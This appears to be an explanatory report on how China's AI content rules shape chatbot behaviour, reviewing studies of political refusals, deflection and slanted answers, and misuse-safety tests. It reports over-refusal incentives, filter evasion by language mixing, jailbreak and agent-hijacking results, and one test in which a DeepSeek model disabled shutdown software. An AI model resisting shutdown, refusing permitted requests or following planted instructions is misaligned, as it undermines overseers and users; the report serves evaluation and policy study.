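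Word lists are easy to evade, so companies add classifiers. Huan Li, a chatbot developer, told McMorrow and Hu that these resemble email spam filters. The classifier sorts each output into a category, and if the category is sensitive, the system replaces the answer. If the check runs while the answer is appearing on screen, the user can read part of it before it vanishes. Users can also disguise the subject. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's public chatbot deleted messages on taboo subjects, but Peter Gostev, head of AI at the greeting card company Moonpig, got it to discuss Tiananmen by mixing languages and swapping words.

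Human monitors handle the cases that software can't settle, and the standard requires a company to employ enough of them for the size of its service. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints, and the company has to use their findings to improve the model's output. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese censorship in general works in a similar way, with AI tools scanning material first and human reviewers judging the ambiguous cases. Large technology companies probably have whole teams for this, according to Bit Wise. A start-up might have only a few people, who would often find a bad answer after the user had read it or shared a screenshot.

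The start-up also has to keep its keywords and questions current and repeat the safety assessment after every important model update. The standard does not define "important", so a company could avoid a full retest by calling a change minor. Yet further training can alter political answers even when engineers are trying to improve something else.

Updates can also make a model more restrictive. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, it released a version of its V3 model that was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*, which used data from the website SpeechMap. The article suggests that DeepSeek's success had attracted closer government attention, though it infers this from the timing.

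### What the work costs

No developer appears to publish how it divides its staff or computing power between content compliance and other safety work. Colville and colleagues note that Chinese companies also do not publish their safety assessments, keyword lists or test questions. Outsiders can therefore only estimate how much staff time and computing power compliance takes.

If writing a question takes five minutes and judging an answer takes one, the standard's minimum of 3,000 questions across three question banks would take 250 hours to write. Judging the minimum of 1,600 answers by hand would take about 27 hours, and checking 4,000 items of training text at the same speed would take about 67. One person could do all this in about nine weeks. Under the Journal's 2024 figures, a company would have to write between 25,000 and 80,000 questions, which would take one person roughly one to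 three and a half years. Language models can draft many of the questions, so the work may take much less time.

A company of 50 people can afford the minimum testing that the written rules require. Safety annotation probably costs more, because the company may need tens of thousands of examples and two people have to handle each one. Delay could cost even more. A start-up that waits several months for approval has to pay its staff without earning anything from the app, while a large company has income from its other products. Large companies can also spread the cost of a question bank over many more users.

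### Why chatbots refuse more than they have to

A forbidden answer about Xi Jinping can delay a launch or lead to penalties, while an unnecessary refusal usually just annoys a user. Let p be the probability that an answer would break the rules, L the company's loss if it does, and c the loss from refusing a harmless question. Refusing has the lower expected loss when pL > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/(c + L). If L is 1,000 times c, the company should refuse whenever p is above about 0.1%. Among questions near that threshold, it would refuse hundreds of harmless ones for every forbidden answer it prevented.

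The real ratio is unknown, but companies behave as if it were high. A developer in Shanghai told McMorrow and Hu that models have to respond during the CAC's tests, "but once they go live, no one is watching". The developer said some companies had imposed a blanket ban on topics related to Xi to avoid trouble. Industry insiders cited Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, which rejected most questions about him.

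The standard tries to prevent this by requiring a model to refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The cap does rule out a model that avoids politics altogether, but it has several weaknesses:

- It applies to an average. A bank of 500 permitted questions needs only 20 about China's political system. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4%.
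- It applies to the model. A filter that the company adds after the test can block questions that the model itself would answer.
- The standard does not define refusal. Baidu's chatbot responded to sensitive questions by telling users to "try a different question", and a lenient tester might not count such a deflection.

Chatbots must still answer ordinary questions after launch, and officials can check for over-restriction by using the live app. Competition also limits refusals, because users can switch to a more helpful chatbot. In the extract from Woo's report in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, people familiar with the government's thinking said it did not want to regulate so heavily that China fell behind the United States. But according to the same extract, authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in a three-month campaign. Given both facts, a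 compliance manager would probably still err on the side of refusing.

### Restrictions in the model and in the service

If the start-up publishes its model's parameters, people who download them do not get the company's filters or human monitors. They do not get its weekly keyword updates either, because, as China Media Project points out, these updates control the model only when it is connected to the internet.

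The 90% test on unfiltered output affects users outside China. If regulators tested only the finished app, a company could keep most of its political restrictions in the filters and publish a much less restricted model. Because regulators also expect the raw model to pass, the company has to train the restrictions into the parameters, and anyone who downloads the same version receives them.

Users can remove some of these restrictions, though refusals seem easier to remove than slanted answers. After DeepSeek's rise in 2025, developers released "abliterated" copies of its model, altered to stop them from refusing requests. Colville and colleagues report that these copies still gave answers that followed official narratives. The researchers also tested models from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of this slant.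 Their study was qualitative, so it does not show how often ordinary users would get such answers.

The rules place few direct demands on releasing a model's parameters. The standard covers services offered to the public through an app or a programming interface that lets other software call the model, and its main requirements do not mention publishing parameters. If the start-up only uploaded its model to a site for developers, the standard would not clearly apply, but it would apply to a company that used the model to run a public chatbot in China.

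A service available only abroad also falls outside the Interim Measures, so the start-up could train a less restricted version for foreign customers. But it would have to pay for a second round of fine-tuning and testing, and maintain two models. Colville and colleagues found that most of the models China exports through government forums and partnerships are filed versions or fine-tuned copies of them.

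The rules for a business product depend on who uses it. If the start-up sells its model to a bank for internal use by employees, the model is in principle exempt from filing. If the bank puts the model into an app for its customers, the public-service rules apply, and the standard also calls for extra protection in financial information services. A company that sells to both markets has a practical reason to build one compliant model and use it for both.

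## How the rules show up in model behaviour

If China's value mandate affects what chatbots do, Chinese models should treat politics in China differently from the same politics elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking ten models for help with political activities and changing almost nothing except the country. Other researchers have counted refusals and errors, compared a model's reasoning with its answers, and asked models to describe photographs. Most of them found that Chinese models restrict sensitive political content more than foreign ones do, but none could establish that regulation was the reason.

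### The same request about a different country

Each request came from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of each request, set in Chinese cities, a foreign democracy such as Canada or France, or invented towns, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The requests covered 18 policy topics, including pensions, elections and online speech. They also varied in whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to organise other people (in a petition drive or a boycott, for instance) or research and write alone. This produced 216 political requests for each model.

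Four of the models came from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four from American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The other two were small models with published parameters, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of English-language requests that each group explicitly refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place | Organising others | Working alone |
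|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models treated foreign and fictional places much the same, but treated China differently. Kimi, for example, gave a user a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels. A model that avoided political requests in general would have refused in both cases.

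The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, and nearly all of those refusals were of requests to organise people. The published averages imply that the American models refused about 45% of requests to organise something in China, and almost none of the same requests elsewhere. These refusals may have been meant to protect the user, since organising a protest in China can be dangerous, but the study did not test this. Chinese developers' models are therefore not the only ones that are especially cautious about China, but the gap between their refusal rates for China and for foreign countries was larger, at 62 percentage points compared with 23 for the American models.

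The same study provides good evidence that Chinese models are stricter about China, but little evidence that they are especially strict about political harm in general. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests, of the kind a would-be dictator might make, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers divided the eight models into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. About 24% of the divisions gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243), so the result was not statistically significant. It also depended on the choice of models, since the difference fell to −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini.

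### Organising people and criticising the government

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together. One explanation is that rulers learn about corruption and failed policies from complaints, while organised groups can threaten their rule. Liu and colleagues expected models to follow the same pattern.

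The Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests to work alone and 59.7% of requests to organise others. Even when the user supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. The models therefore refused citizens who wanted to rally people behind a policy more often than those who wanted to write against it alone (41.7%). For non-political events, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

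This pattern is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than the gap between countries. The two small open models showed an even larger increase, from 5.6% to 48.6%, and one of them is American. The published figures average the two models, so the Chinese one may account for most of the increase. But the American group's refusals also rose by 14.5 points, which suggests that ordinary safety training can make a model more likely to refuse requests about political organising.

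The Chinese models were also stricter than the social media research would predict. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. That figure is an average across all three settings, so the rate for criticism of China's own government was presumably higher.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising, meaning that it was not an attempt to organise people, 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to classify 62 of the 432 items, all of which concerned political organising in China. Inability to tell criticism from organising therefore can't explain most of the excess refusals. These refusals are consistent with companies' incentive to over-restrict, though safety training on other subjects could also have made the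 models refuse more political requests.

Liu and colleagues argue that such broad refusals deprive the government of useful information about public complaints. This seems less of a problem with a chatbot than on a public forum, because the operator still receives the user's message even when the model refuses.

### Refusal in English, deflection in Chinese

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect on the Chinese models (29.2 points, compared with 27.1 in English), but the country gap fell from 62 points to about 20. The gap shrank partly because the models more often withheld help without saying so. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice.

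Counting deflections as failures to help widened the Chinese-language gap, but it remained smaller than the English-language gap. This does not fit well with the simple explanation that developers train their models to pass a Chinese test, because such training should have at least as much effect in Chinese. Developers may teach approved answers more thoroughly in Chinese and rely on blunter refusals in English. They also have a reason to prefer deflection, because the national standard limits refusals without defining them.

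In a separate test, 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English did not hold when the request was reworded. Across all the models, a model's strictness did not predict whether its refusals would hold. Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The Chinese-language results are also provisional, because AI reviewers coded the responses and nobody has yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

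### Missing and inaccurate answers

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on Chinese social media. Four models were Chinese and five were American, and all but two dated from 2023.

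When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Accuracy distinguished the two groups less clearly. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Some wrong answers disputed the premise of the question and others avoided the subject. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear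 weapons. That could be a result of censorship, but weak models also generate false biographies of people they have little data on.

Restrictions sometimes affected questions that were barely political. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* and found few outright refusals. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could also check whether the answer left out something the reasoning had discussed. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which the authorities had censored at least one article. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the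 topic but the answer contained none of them.

These figures may be consistent with Pan and Xu's 36%. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard refusals, while Pan and Xu also counted polite statements that the model could not answer. Pan and Xu also asked many questions about individual dissidents, who may be a more sensitive subject than a broad topic such as public health.

The 72 cases suggest that R1 often has information that it leaves out of its answers. Most involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. However, the method relied on matching words, so it could mistake a paraphrase for an omission. The comparison set was also small. Its 20 topics, none about China, produced no omissions, but a sample of that size would have no omissions about one time in ten even if the true omission rate were also 11%.

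Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "government" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's. This is weaker evidence, because V3 has political restrictions of its own and two models will choose different words anyway.

Finished apps can behave differently from their underlying models because they include the company's filters. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 questions to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. DeepSeek began to list Chinese Nobel laureates, but the whole answer vanished when it reached the letters "Liu". DeepSeek refused more often than the other two, which gave longer and sometimes more misleading answers. These examples are useful, but the group did not ask foreign chatbots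 the same questions for comparison.

### From refusal to reframing

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour that is harder for users to notice, in which a model gives a fluent answer that favours the Chinese government's account. One response described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade".

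One study tested nine small models that can read images, seven from China and two from elsewhere, using 200 images on ten politically sensitive subjects. In some tests the model described a photograph, and in others it answered a written question about the person or event. Each test ran in Chinese and English, producing 21,708 responses. Two AI judges each rated every response.

Across four successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell overall, while answers that favoured the official account became about seven times as common.

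| Model | Explicit refusals (%) | Answers favouring the official account (%) | Median answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

This trend would fit a regulatory system that limits refusals and requires models to discuss China's political system acceptably. But it was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Even an unbroken rise across four releases gives that p-value, so no trend could have reached significance. The releases also differed in size, and the last one had a new architecture.

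Some of the rise across Qwen releases might come from longer answers, or from more capable models recognising more people and events, rather than from stricter political training. Longer answers have more room for a slanted phrase, and a model that does not recognise a dissident in a photograph cannot repeat the official view of him. When the researchers named the subject in writing, 36.5% of answers favoured the official account, compared with 9.8% when they showed the same subjects as images.

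Across all the tests, 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers favoured the official account, compared with 4.0% of the foreign models' answers. The difference was largest on the most sensitive images. But the second AI judge's ratings gave a ratio of only 1.6 to 1, about half the first judge's estimate, and the difference between the two groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison is also uncertain because it included only two foreign models.

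Human experts often disagreed about which answers favoured the government. The main AI judge also missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher than reported. Simpler methods would do much worse. Three basic detectors, based on wording and answer length, together missed 83.5% of the slanted answers.

### Chinese models differ, and foreign ones can pass

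Models filed under the same rules can behave differently, which suggests that regulation alone does not determine behaviour. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting various claims. For most of the Chinese models, compliance was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for factually grounded claims critical of China than for comparable harmless claims. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not show such a sharp drop.

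Foreign models can also do well on questions based on Chinese rules. Cui, Fang and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese for *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (2026). Claude 4.5 gave acceptable responses 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for Qwen3 and 95.7% for GPT-5.1. Five of the 11 foreign models reached the required level. The averages for Chinese and foreign models differed most on socialist core values and China's constitution, and least on commercial matters.

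These scores are far above GPT-4o's 7.1% in the Fudan University test, probably because the Tongji questions covered the full range of risks and a model could often comply by refusing. Any carefully trained model would respond acceptably to many questions about discrimination or crime. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that Chinese regulation shaped the model.

### Why this does not prove that regulation is the cause

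A developer's country affects more than the AI rules it has to follow. A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese text than developers elsewhere do and serves mostly Chinese users. It has also worked under internet censorship laws much older than the 2023 Interim Measures, and its managers may be more cautious than any rule requires. Each of these could make its models avoid political subjects.

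Models can pick up some censorship from their training data, even without any rule on AI. Decades of deletion have left gaps in the Chinese internet, while state media remain easy to find. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The effect disappears in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. China's rules are unlikely to have shaped how Western companies trained these models, so the data are the most plausible explanation. In the image study, too, the two foreign models favoured the official account more often in Chinese (6.4%) than in English (1.6%).

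Researchers have tried to separate the effects of data from those of deliberate restriction by comparing languages, but their results conflict:

- Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, though the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
- Yang and colleagues found answers favouring the official account nearly three times as often in Chinese, a difference about as large as the one between Chinese and foreign models.
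- Liu and colleagues found a much larger country gap in English.
- Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that several Chinese ones did worse in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English.

Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, suggests that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers. His ten questions are too few to support that conclusion, and he used Traditional script for the Chinese, which may have produced less restricted answers. The four studies also measured different things, and a model could refuse more in one language while slanting its answers more in the other.

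Pan and Xu also argue against the data explanation by pointing out that the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which brought them closer to the American models. This result makes general weakness or different consumer tastes unlikely as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against the data explanation, because past censorship would also have left the largest gaps in the data on the most sensitive subjects.

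Stronger evidence comes from models that withhold knowledge they have. R1 discussed topics in its reasoning that it left out of its answers, and three Chinese models often refused to help with criticism they recognised as harmless. Gaps in knowledge cannot explain this, so some developers probably trained their models to withhold such answers or added filters to block them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identifies an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that it associates with Chinese government positions. This suggests that some of the behaviour comes from the models' parameters and not just from filters, but does not show which stage of training produced it.

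Even deliberate restrictions may not result from the AI rules. Chinese search engines and social networks censored content long before 2023, and a company with that experience would probably have restricted its chatbot even if no filing procedure existed. The Interim Measures and the standard may therefore have much less effect than Chinese censorship as a whole.

The timing of model releases is only weak evidence that the Measures caused the refusals. Pan and Xu's version of ChatGLM was based on a release from before the Measures took effect, and it refused only 10% of questions, far fewer than the later Chinese models. But this is one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference. GLM 5.2 makes that explanation more plausible, because it belongs to the same family and was the exception in Quelle and colleagues' study three years after the Measures took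 effect. Its developer may have been less restrictive than its competitors throughout.

### Comparisons that would do better

A better study would compare versions of the same model from before and after filing. The developer, language and most of the training data would stay the same, so changes in behaviour would be easier to attribute to filing. Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' paired requests to measure the country gap in each version, counting deflections and slanted answers as well as refusals.

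They would also need similar models that did not go through filing, because all models change over time. Exempt models that companies use only internally might serve as the comparison. The estimated effect would be the change in the filed models minus the change in the unfiled ones. Suppose the country gap grew from 40 to 60 points in the filed models and from 40 to 45 in the unfiled ones. The estimate would be 20 − 5, or 15 points.

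This method could still underestimate the effect. A company that expects a political test will restrict its model before first submitting it, so the "before" version already reflects the rules. A version from before the company began preparing for a public launch would be a better baseline, but companies rarely publish either version. Public updates, such as the DeepSeek V3 release that became more evasive in 2025, are easier to study, but outsiders usually don't know whether a regulator asked for the change.

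Comparing the domestic and overseas versions of one model would be more practical. Researchers would need to test both in the same languages, preferably without the company's filters. Any difference would still reflect both the law and the market, because the company might adapt its product to Chinese users' tastes even without the rules. Differences on harmless subjects could give some idea of how much of the gap comes from the market.

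Apple's planned launch of its AI features in China may soon provide a case like this. Apple already offers them elsewhere, so outsiders could put identical requests to both versions, though any difference might come partly from Alibaba's data and methods.

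## Whether content compliance makes models safer in other ways

A Chinese developer that has trained its chatbot to refuse questions about separatism already has most of what it needs to make the chatbot refuse requests for malware, but it may not do so. Tests since 2025 have generally found Chinese models easier to misuse than the leading American ones, though some newer Chinese models do better. These tests compare different companies' models, so they can't show how a Chinese model would have behaved without content rules.

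### How the work could carry over

Many compliance tools can be used for other subjects. Engineers can train a classifier to detect phishing emails as easily as essays on Taiwanese independence. A company that already employs annotators and monitors can add fraud or self-harm to their instructions for much less than building a team from nothing would cost. Refusal training might also carry over to other subjects without additional training, if a model that learns to decline many kinds of forbidden request learns a general concept of a forbidden request.

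The Chinese standard requires some of this breadth. Its 31 risks include promoting terrorism, several kinds of discrimination, invasion of privacy and endangering other people's physical or mental health. The last would presumably cover a chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide.

Other Chinese practices could help too. Bit Wise notes that chatbots usually close the conversation after a refusal, which makes it harder for a user to keep rewording the request. A 2024 standard on machine learning security has detailed requirements on resisting adversarial attacks, and parts of it may apply to language models. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), an assessment of AI companies by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, commended several safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, including content labelling and incident reporting. These practices help people spot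 fakes and failures, but labelling generated images does not stop a model from helping a hacker.

### Why it might not

The strictest requirements cover the fewest subjects. According to Bit Wise, the May 2024 draft of the standard required models to refuse only questions about political risks and discrimination. The keyword library has the same focus. Helping with every request for malware would not lower a model's score on this kind of refusal test. The standard dropped a clause on frontier risks that named deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons but gave no details or tests.

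The form of the test also matters, because a question bank measures whether a model responds correctly to plainly worded questions that the developer wrote, while someone who wants to misuse a model will disguise the request and try again after each refusal. If a model complies with 5% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 30 disguises will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A 95% refusal rate may be good enough for a regulator who wants most users to see acceptable answers most of the time, but it is much less reassuring when one success could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

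Political and criminal requests also differ in how easy they are to recognise. Names, dates and places often identify a forbidden political subject. But a request to find a software flaw looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so the model has to judge the user's purpose. Training a model to recognise political subjects may teach it little about judging purpose. Liu and colleagues' preliminary finding that stricter models' refusals were no more durable also suggests that a model can refuse often without refusing reliably.

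### What the US government found

The best-known tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies.

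According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get round a model's restrictions). The American reference models responded to 8%. CAISI also tested agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with software, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

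TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* cites the full report's finding that DeepSeek R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for the American models. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, so the results reflect refusal training but not any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

If training models to refuse political requests also made them refuse criminal ones, the result should have been better than 94%. But the figure does not show that political training made DeepSeek's models worse, since they might have been just as easy to jailbreak without it. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which weakly suggests that political training does help. However, R1-0528 was an update of R1, and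 DeepSeek could have improved both kinds of training at once for unrelated reasons.

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave no results on resistance to misuse. It returned to the subject in July 2026 with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and this time the results were mixed:

- **Malicious cyber requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It did so even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.
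- **Exploit development.** On ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, without any openly malicious wording, it never refused.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it. It also held out longer against automated attacks than other models with published parameters, though not as long as the closed American models.

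The difference between the two cyber results fits the argument about recognition. GLM-5.2 refused requests whose wording revealed a bad purpose and helped with the others. Some American safeguards address this by running a separate classifier on the conversation, and CAISI left these classifiers on when it tested the American models. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because that is how people would run a downloaded copy. Some of the gap therefore comes from the software around the models rather than their training.

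GLM-5.2 also fits poorly with the idea that political strictness makes a model safer. It was the Chinese model that Quelle and colleagues found less restrictive than its competitors about claims critical of China, but it had better misuse safeguards than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. One model is weak evidence, and the result for GLM-5.2 is the opposite of the result for R1-0528.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did less well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no defenders. The testers switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure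 their full abilities, so these results don't show whether Kimi K3's safeguards were better or worse than theirs.

### How far to trust a rival government

CAISI is part of the US government, which openly competes with China over AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI chose the models and benchmarks, and outsiders cannot repeat the whole evaluation because some of the benchmarks are private.

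The numbers may still be right. CAISI published favourable findings about GLM-5.2, which it would have had little reason to do if its work were purely political. Other groups have also reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek with their own tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards with success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

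American models can be jailbroken too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another. Developers can therefore make misuse much harder, even if they cannot prevent it altogether.

### Tests from inside China

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, monitors models from 15 developers in China and abroad for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control. Its results for the third quarter of 2025, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, show that vulnerability to jailbreaking extends well beyond China. On a test with 31 jailbreaking methods, only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

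Refusals of harmful scientific questions were even less reliable. On one set of biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. On a similar chemistry set, 30% of models refused more than 80%, and 25% refused fewer than 40%. These figures show that weak safeguards are common, but the summary does not break them down by country, so they do not show that Chinese models account for most of the low scores.

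Concordia also tracked how the models' risks changed over the year. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then less risky in the cyber, biological and chemical areas. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, while GPT and Claude stayed low-risk throughout. All four Chinese companies worked under the same content rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why their models changed differently.

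In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, because models' ability to do harm may grow faster. Part of the increase may also come from a new version of the monitoring platform, which Concordia launched in July.

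In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 tests of a new DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned of imminent shutdown. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

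A model could pass every content test in the national standard and still behave like this, because none of the tests gives the model a task to carry out. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the problems found in testing were common to large AI models and not specific to DeepSeek.

### Political words and insecure code

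Political training might also make a model less reliable at tasks unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this by giving DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and changing only the description of the customer, for example to a financial institution based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It paired each task with each of 121 descriptions and sent every pair five times, making 30,250 requests. CrowdStrike ran the model from its published parameters, without outside filters.

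CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger words and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

The Tibet figure is somewhat uncertain. Each description was used to generate 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also came from 250 programs, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points, and one or two of 121 descriptions would show a rise of 8 points or more by chance. CrowdStrike also found that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. This broader result is more reliable because each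 of these presumably appeared in many descriptions.

Another AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and its judgments matched a human expert's in 91% of 85 sampled responses. Random mistakes by this model would tend to hide a difference between customers. Its mistakes could create a false difference only if it marked code as vulnerable more often when the code was written for Tibetans than when the same code was written for someone else.

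CrowdStrike then asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The program looked finished but didn't check who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The company said it didn't have enough information to determine the cause. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. Instead it suggested emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. Under this explanation, training R1 to follow the party's line taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and the association affected the code it wrote.

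R1 might instead have learned the association from ordinary Chinese text, without any special political training. It is also possible that any client with a bad reputation might have the same effect. CrowdStrike included "run by the Islamic State" in its list of descriptions but did not publish a separate result for it. It also did not publish the effect of the trigger words on the two Western models it tested. Those figures would help show whether the effect has a Chinese cause or reflects a general weakness of language models.

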